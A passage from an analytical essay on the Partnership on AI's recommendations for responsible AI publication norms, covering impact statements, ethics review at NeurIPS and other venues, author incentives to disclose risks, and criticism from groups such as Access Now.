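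The Partnership on AI (PAI) anticipated this kind of case in a footnote. It accepted that an incremental improvement could push a technology past a tipping point, but thought the separate risk review was the better place to deal with it. It reasoned that making researchers list well-known harms again would achieve little, whereas a risk panel could consider delaying or withholding the paper. PAI made an exception for contributions that make the technology vastly more scalable, saying that researchers should reflect on that aspect.

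The first part of this reply is only partly convincing. Another paragraph on the evils of surveillance would be useless, but someone has to send the paper to the risk panel, and a two-line statement with a citation gives reviewers little reason to do so. The authors are best placed to notice that false alarms have fallen to a manageable number.

The exception largely solves the problem, but it changes the rule so that how much reflection is needed depends on how much the work changes what people can practically do, not on how novel it is. PAI could have made this the main test. It would also suit the opposite case, a major advance in basic theory, where the useful discussion might be very short even if the contribution is huge. PAI noted that a new version of gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a model during training, has far too many possible applications for anyone to list.

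PAI said that what reviewers expect should also depend on how close the research is to applications and how much is at stake in them. Ashurst and colleagues later gave novelty and closeness to deployment equal prominence, but still described proportionality as an open question.

### Keeping candour apart from rejection

The Partnership on AI (PAI) recommended that conferences and journals conduct two separate reviews because authors will describe fewer dangers if a venue rejects papers for the dangers they describe. The venue then learns less, and the most candid authors fare worst. PAI therefore wanted the first set of reviewers to reward a thorough discussion, however alarming its content, and warned the second set not to rely solely on the author's account.

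A simple model shows what this arrangement needs in order to work. Let $r$ be the chance that a venue rejects a paper once it knows of a particular serious risk, $q$ the chance that reviewers discover the risk without the author's help, and $s$ the added chance of rejection for a thin discussion. An author who discloses the risk faces a rejection chance of $r$. One who hides it faces about $qr + s$. Hiding the risk therefore pays when

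$$r(1-q) > s$$

With invented figures of $r = 20\%$, $q = 25\%$ and $s = 5\%$, a candid author faces a 20% chance of rejection and a silent one 10%. If an expert panel could find 90% of such risks by itself, the silent author's chance of rejection would rise to 23%, and candour would be the better policy.

So the separation depends heavily on the panel finding risks independently. This is awkward for PAI, which justified asking authors by saying they know their own work best. If that is true, $q$ will often be low, particularly for subtle dangers in new techniques.

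Keeping the two judgements apart inside one venue is also hard. Even if different reviewers apply different criteria, the author gets a single decision and may suspect that a frank paragraph influenced it, which the word "solely" allows. The tasks can also overlap in practice. At NeurIPS 2020, according to Prunkl and colleagues, ethics advisers assessed 13 papers that reviewers had flagged. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, which in some cases included rewriting the impact statement.

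Hecht and colleagues would have set $r$ to zero. They thought venues should publish a sound paper even if everyone agreed it would do more harm than good, but should reject papers that misrepresent their effects. In exchange, they wanted universities and employers to count a habit of harmful projects against a researcher in hiring and promotion decisions. This moves the penalty from the paper to the author's career, where it could be larger.

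Venues can reduce the problem without giving up the power to reject. A risk panel could write its own assessment before reading the author's, so that it depends less on the author's candour. Looking first for a safer form of publication, as PAI recommended, also lowers $r$. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), a later article led by PAI staff, suggested that venues might begin with voluntary review, partly to remove the incentive to game it. These measures would probably make authors franker about moderate risks, but an author who expects outright rejection would still have a good reason to say nothing.

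### The risks PAI admitted

PAI applied its own advice to the white paper and listed what could go wrong with the recommendations. The table matches each risk with the recommendation it most threatens.

| Admitted risk | Recommendation most exposed | How it could go wrong | PAI's suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | 1 and 5: extra reporting and wider peer review | Authors lose research time before deadlines, and overworked reviewers have more to read | A database of reviewers |
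| Box-ticking | 5: wider peer review | Authors write superficial text to satisfy a form and come to resent the exercise | Clear guidance, examples and support from senior leaders |
| False security | 3: early review by research leaders | A team reviews its project once and believes it has found every danger | Repeat the review as the research develops |
| Understated contributions | 1 and 5, through the proportionality rule | Authors claim a smaller advance so that they owe less reflection | None |
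| A roadmap for misuse | 1 and 2: reporting and discussing consequences | A description of possible misuse gives malicious people ideas | Show reviewers the full discussion and redact the public version |
| Curbs on inquiry | 6: separate risk review | Reviewers reject harmless work, or researchers avoid basic science with no obvious benefit | Restrict publication only in rare cases |
| Cultural differences | 6: separate risk review | Reviewers with different values disagree about what is too risky, and authors writing in a second language struggle to explain their view | Discussion forums, varied formats and human rights law as a common reference |

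Understated contributions are probably the least serious of these problems, although PAI offered no remedy. Reviewers reward novelty, so an author who plays down an advance to avoid writing a page about its effects risks having the paper rejected.

Box-ticking is harder to dismiss, and supporters of impact statements disagree about how bad it is. Hecht and colleagues argued that even boilerplate would improve on papers that never mention harm. Prunkl and colleagues thought that statements that omit or underestimate risks could give researchers and readers a false sense of security. Who is right depends on whether anyone relies on the statements. A useless statement that nobody reads wastes a little of the writer's time, but the same statement could do real damage if a company cited it as proof that experts had checked for danger.

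In discussing cultural differences, the Partnership on AI observed that peer review works even though reviewers often disagree about which papers are good enough. But reviewers judging scientific merit have long-established standards to argue about. Prunkl and colleagues give an example of a dispute without such standards. In 2015 the programme committee of SIGCOMM, a computer-networking conference, considered a study of internet censorship that had collected data through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. After long debates, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top about its ethical problems. The committee had no agreed norm to apply, even though research ethics is a much older subject than downstream consequences.

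### What PAI left undone

Agreed categories of risk might reduce some of this disagreement, and the Partnership on AI proposed developing them on the model of the biosafety levels used in life-science laboratories. Research might belong in a higher category if it makes an activity vastly more scalable, affects vulnerable communities, allows the impersonation of humans or could infringe civil liberties. Research in a higher category would receive more scrutiny but would not be presumed harmful. The surveillance example would qualify on at least two of these grounds despite its tiny gain in accuracy, so risk levels would address the main weakness of the proportionality rule. PAI offered only an incomplete list of factors and did not define the levels.

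PAI also didn't provide staff for the second review. It proposed a database of experts, similar to the pool it had suggested for difficult release decisions. But venues generally don't pay reviewers, and while a professor's university may treat reviewing as part of the job, a community advocate may have no employer willing to do the same. PAI didn't design an AI counterpart to the US biosecurity board either.

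The last task was to develop rules for deploying products. Aviation has established safety standards, methods of risk analysis and ways of holding people accountable, and PAI noted that the AI industry had nothing similar. This gap limits the white paper's reach, because publishing AI research and launching a product often overlap. If a company releases a new system without submitting a paper, the reviewers in the fifth and sixth recommendations never assess it.

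## What conferences, journals and laboratories did with the recommendations

Conferences adopted several measures like those PAI recommended, but most did not come from PAI. NeurIPS had announced its best-known measures before the white paper appeared. One journal cited the white paper when it changed its rules. Later measures at other venues resemble the recommendations but have no clear link to them.

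| Date | Measure | Relation to the white paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | NeurIPS requires a broader impact statement in every paper and starts an ethics review | Came first |
| March 2021 | NeurIPS replaces the statement with a checklist | Came first, by six weeks |
| 2021 | *Nature Machine Intelligence* announces ethical statements for research that identifies people | Cites it |
| 2022 | CVPR, a computer-vision conference, "strongly encourages" authors to discuss consequences | Resembles it, but adapts NeurIPS guidelines |
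| 2023 | NeurIPS publishes a code of ethics | Resembles it |

### NeurIPS moved first

The impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020 did not count towards the page limit. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that the exercise was not applicable. The consequences of a poor statement were unclear. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) pointed out in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that the conference's FAQ ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while its call for papers warned that papers could be rejected on ethical grounds.

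In March 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors could put this discussion anywhere in the paper, but it counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised by a page. They could also leave it out without risking rejection. The organisers said they made the change because authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. In its white paper, the Partnership on AI welcomed the checklist as a step towards giving authors and reviewers more structure.

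Most authors used the flexibility to leave out any discussion of effects on society. In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) judged that 90% of the 1,898 papers accepted in 2020 included some attempt at a statement. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found that 768 of the 2021 papers, or 32.9%, discussed effects on society.

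Liu and colleagues used a program that searched for phrases such as "societal impact", so they may have missed some discussions. They read 12 of the 1,566 papers it had not flagged and found no missed discussions. A sample that small cannot rule out that around 22% of the unflagged papers contained one, but even then fewer than half of all the papers would have included a discussion. PAI wanted reviewers to count a poor discussion against a paper, but NeurIPS had moved away from this.

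### One journal cited the white paper

The clearest direct use of the recommendations was at the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. In a 2021 editorial that cited the white paper, the journal said it would ask for an ethical statement when research involves identifying individuals and related sensitive data, according to Srikumar and colleagues. In 2022, they described the policy as also covering the detection of people or groups, including work with behavioural and socio-economic data.

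The endorsement by *Nature Machine Intelligence* was not independent, because the journal had helped to shape the advice it was following. PAI credited Liesbeth Venema of the journal and eight other outside people with significant contributions to the white paper.

The policy is also narrower than PAI's advice. PAI wanted every author to discuss downstream consequences, whereas the journal asked only those whose work involves identifying or detecting people. That would cover face recognition but not, for example, a text generator that criminals could use for phishing. PAI had also tried to keep the consequences of research separate from the way a team conducts it, but the journal reasoned that nobody can separate them completely.

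### Similar measures elsewhere

Other venues chose lighter measures. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, required authors to acknowledge a code of ethics when submitting a paper, but did not expect them to discuss ethics unless necessary. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for conferences on language technology, adopted a checklist for responsible research. Stanford University went further with its Ethics and Society Review, which requires AI researchers applying for funding to identify risks to society and explain how their project's design will reduce them. This resembles PAI's advice to review consequences early, and it gives reviewers leverage before the work begins.

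PAI probably deserves little credit for these measures. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) describes impact statements and expert ethics reviews as spreading from NeurIPS to other venues, and CVPR adapted its wording from the NeurIPS guidelines. Hecht and colleagues had proposed the basic idea in 2018, before PAI's project began.

In December 2022 Srikumar and colleagues wrote that most conferences and journals, including the leading computer-vision conferences, had not started any ethics review. They apparently did not count CVPR's encouragement to authors as a review. The gap is awkward because computer vision includes face recognition and fake video, two of PAI's main examples.

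### What authors wrote in their statements

Most of the evidence on whether impact statements work comes from NeurIPS 2020. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 people recruited through online research channels and social media. About three-quarters had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of those submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from anyone outside the team. More than 75% believed the conference had ignored the statements when choosing papers.

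Some respondents valued being made to think about their impact, while others were scornful. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. Abuhamad and Rheault did not compare their respondents with NeurIPS authors in general, and people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. The survey is therefore good evidence that these attitudes existed, but not of how common they were.

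Ashurst and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About a quarter of papers in theory and optimisation opted out, compared with 2% of those on applications. To measure tone, the team counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative", and found an average of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement, respectively. They called this a crude proxy, because an author can mention a medical use without calling it good.

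The statements also varied in length by field, averaging 166 words in computer vision papers and 223 in language processing papers, even after Ashurst and colleagues left out one extremely long statement. A longer statement isn't necessarily better, but the difference should have worried PAI, because there is no obvious reason why research on recognising and generating images should need less discussion than research on text.

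Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and grouped them by theme. Efficiency was the most common theme they counted, appearing in 30% of statements, and authors mostly treated it as a technical benefit. Bias appeared in 24%, privacy in 19%, and effects on the media, such as fake news, in 6%. Many authors mentioned a danger only in a brief caveat near the end. Some denied any danger, including one team who wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research".

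The 2021 statements, which were optional, were not clearly better. Liu and colleagues coded a random sample of 231. Although NeurIPS had asked about negative effects, 36% of the statements discussed positive ones. Only 26 proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five reported that the authors had put one into practice. Many authors blamed possible harm on malicious users, biased data or people misapplying the method, all of which they seemed to regard as outside their control.

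Abuhamad contributed significantly to PAI's white paper, and Ashurst gave feedback on it. Both had reason to hope that impact statements would succeed, which makes their mostly disappointing findings more credible. Ashurst and colleagues cautioned that one year of statements, written with little guidance and few examples, could not show what such statements might eventually achieve.

### How ethics review worked

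NeurIPS expanded its ethics review in 2021. In 2020 it had sent its advisers only 13 papers, all with strong technical reviews. In 2021 it recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them flagged papers whether or not the papers were likely to be accepted. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, about 3%.

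The NeurIPS organisers meant the ethics review to be "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers often asked only for more discussion, but sometimes they wanted new experiments, a different dataset or limits on sharing code. NeurIPS accepted eight papers conditionally, and all eight eventually met the conditions. It rejected one paper from the main track on ethical grounds because the authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

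The weakest part of the process was deciding which papers needed an ethics review. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers ($23 \times 22 / 882$), so chance alone does not explain the agreement. Still, each committee missed about seven in eight of the papers the other flagged.

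The ethics reviewers also often disagreed. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that, among flagged papers with two ethics reviews, the reviewers agreed there was no problem in about 35% of cases and disagreed in about 26%. Late in the process, the organisers searched all the submissions for keywords and found papers that nobody had flagged. Some used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and others were about surveillance or generating faces and voices.

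These results matter for PAI's proposal of a separate risk review, which depends on reviewers finding dangers that authors leave out. But NeurIPS rejected only one of more than 9,000 main-track submissions on ethical grounds, so authors risked little by being candid. A venue that rejected papers on these grounds more often would give authors a stronger reason to leave out risks, and would also need much more reliable reviewers to make its decisions fair.

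Ethics review can also shift from downstream consequences to more familiar questions of research ethics, which reviewers can check against existing rules. In 2021, NAACL, a conference on language technology, conditionally accepted seven papers. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, the conditions mostly concerned details such as the treatment of human participants and approval by institutional review boards.

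NeurIPS kept the system, and reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022 (4.37% of submissions) and 502 in 2023 (3.77%) (NeurIPS, 2023). The rate may have fallen because authors became more careful or because reviewers became less watchful.

None of this research measured whether a statement or review prevented any harm. That would require comparing similar projects with and without the requirement, and probably tracking for years how people used the results. The studies also don't show whether authors changed what they worked on. Srikumar and colleagues suspected that many wrote their statements near the end of a project, when changing course is hardest. The closest thing to evidence of changed behaviour is the five papers in Liu and colleagues' sample whose authors had put a remedy into practice, but those authors might have done so anyway.

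### PAI's follow-up

In February 2022 PAI held a workshop for conference organisers with CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. The 29 participants included organisers of past conferences, ethics specialists and researchers from Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Apple and DeepMind. CIFAR, Partnership on AI and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022) offers organisers a "menu of options" built around five ideas:

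- combine checklists with open-ended statements
- train authors and reviewers through practical exercises
- involve people affected by AI, including the low-paid online workers who label data, and pay them for their time
- give awards for technically excellent papers that also handle ethics well
- slow publication down with rolling deadlines and the chance to revise and resubmit

The participants had clearly learned from NeurIPS. They worried that authors would consider only the items on a checklist, but thought that good prompts could help beginners get started. PAI had advised laboratories to praise candid researchers, and the awards would extend that advice to conferences. Rolling deadlines might change behaviour the most, because they would ease the time pressure that leads authors to write a paragraph just before submitting. But they would also require conferences to reorganise how they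 work.

In a December 2022 comment, also in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Srikumar and colleagues, including PAI staff, asked venues to study the effects of their ethics reviews, experiment with different kinds of review and meet regularly to compare results. PAI had issued its recommendations a year and a half earlier, before there was much evidence about what worked.

### Laboratories left less of a trail

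It is much harder to tell whether laboratories followed PAI's advice, because few documents show it. Nineteen months after the white paper asked companies to publish their review procedures, Srikumar and colleagues still listed the lack of transparency about reviews at corporate laboratories as a concern. They welcomed recent efforts by company research teams, including DeepMind's, to introduce ethics reviews and share what they had learned, but did not attribute these efforts to PAI.

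One of the most thorough discussions of impacts by a laboratory came before the white paper. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had the longest impact statement at NeurIPS that year, at 4,337 words. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and OpenAI named the people who had worked on these analyses. Unlike a doctoral student with a deadline, a large laboratory can assign staff to this work.

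On its project page, the Partnership on AI had listed reasons a company might want an internal review, such as avoiding legal trouble and gaining public trust. It also saw that competition could distort such a review. A talented young researcher might prefer an employer with no review, because publishing everything is better for a career.

PAI suggested that laboratories might earn a certificate for following the advice of its proposed expert pool. The experts would know a laboratory's real reasons for withholding something, which would ease PAI's worry about laboratories presenting commercial secrecy as responsibility. But a company hiding a commercial motive has no reason to consult the experts.

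In 2023 PAI turned to guidance for companies that deploy foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many uses. The white paper had left rules for deploying products for later work.

### The critics and PAI's answers

Many of the researchers who disliked impact statements thought that dealing with the effects of their work was somebody else's job. At the 2022 workshop, Deborah Raji called this the "over-the-wall" view of research: scientists throw their results over a wall to engineers, who throw products over another wall to users. Raji replied that the wall is disappearing as companies do more of the research. Figures from Ashurst and colleagues support this: 39% of the papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020 had at least one author with an industry affiliation. Her argument is weaker for the other 61%, many of which were far from any product.

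A more modest complaint is that researchers lack the expertise to predict social effects. PAI largely agreed. On its project page, it acknowledged that researchers rarely have training in risk assessment and left open who should be responsible for it. By the time of the white paper, PAI had decided that researchers, their employers, publishers, regulators and specialists from other fields should share the work. In the studies of NeurIPS, most of the authors surveyed had worked alone, which suggests that this sharing seldom happened. The critics were therefore right about the statements that researchers actually wrote, but this supports giving researchers help as much as it supports no longer asking them for statements.

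Other critics see voluntary norms as a poor substitute for law. Access Now took this view when it left PAI on 13 October 2020, after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, Access Now (2020) called for human rights impact assessments and "red lines" instead of an approach based on ethics or risk. It also wanted an outright ban on technologies that enable mass surveillance, such as facial recognition. It said PAI's members held views too different for their joint work to be useful for these goals.

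PAI wrote that reducing harm effectively takes action from regulators as well as publication norms, and it recommended human rights law as a reference for judging consequences. A ban on police face recognition would stop a harmful use regardless of what researchers published, but it would not help an author decide whether to release code for a new technique. Still, Access Now had reason to doubt the strength of norms. A company can ignore a norm with few consequences, and even NeurIPS, which can reject papers, almost never did so on ethical grounds.

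Access Now's other complaint was about power within PAI. It described an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said that PAI had not led companies to consult such groups systematically. It was criticizing PAI as a whole, and did not mention publication norms or accuse companies of dictating PAI's conclusions. It resigned almost seven months before the white paper came out.

Being in the majority did not give civil society groups much influence at PAI. It had more than 100 members at the time, and over half were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. PAI's equal split of board seats and its rules on corporate funding offer some protection against companies controlling its work, but they do not address Access Now's main objection that companies could attend the discussions without changing what they did afterwards.
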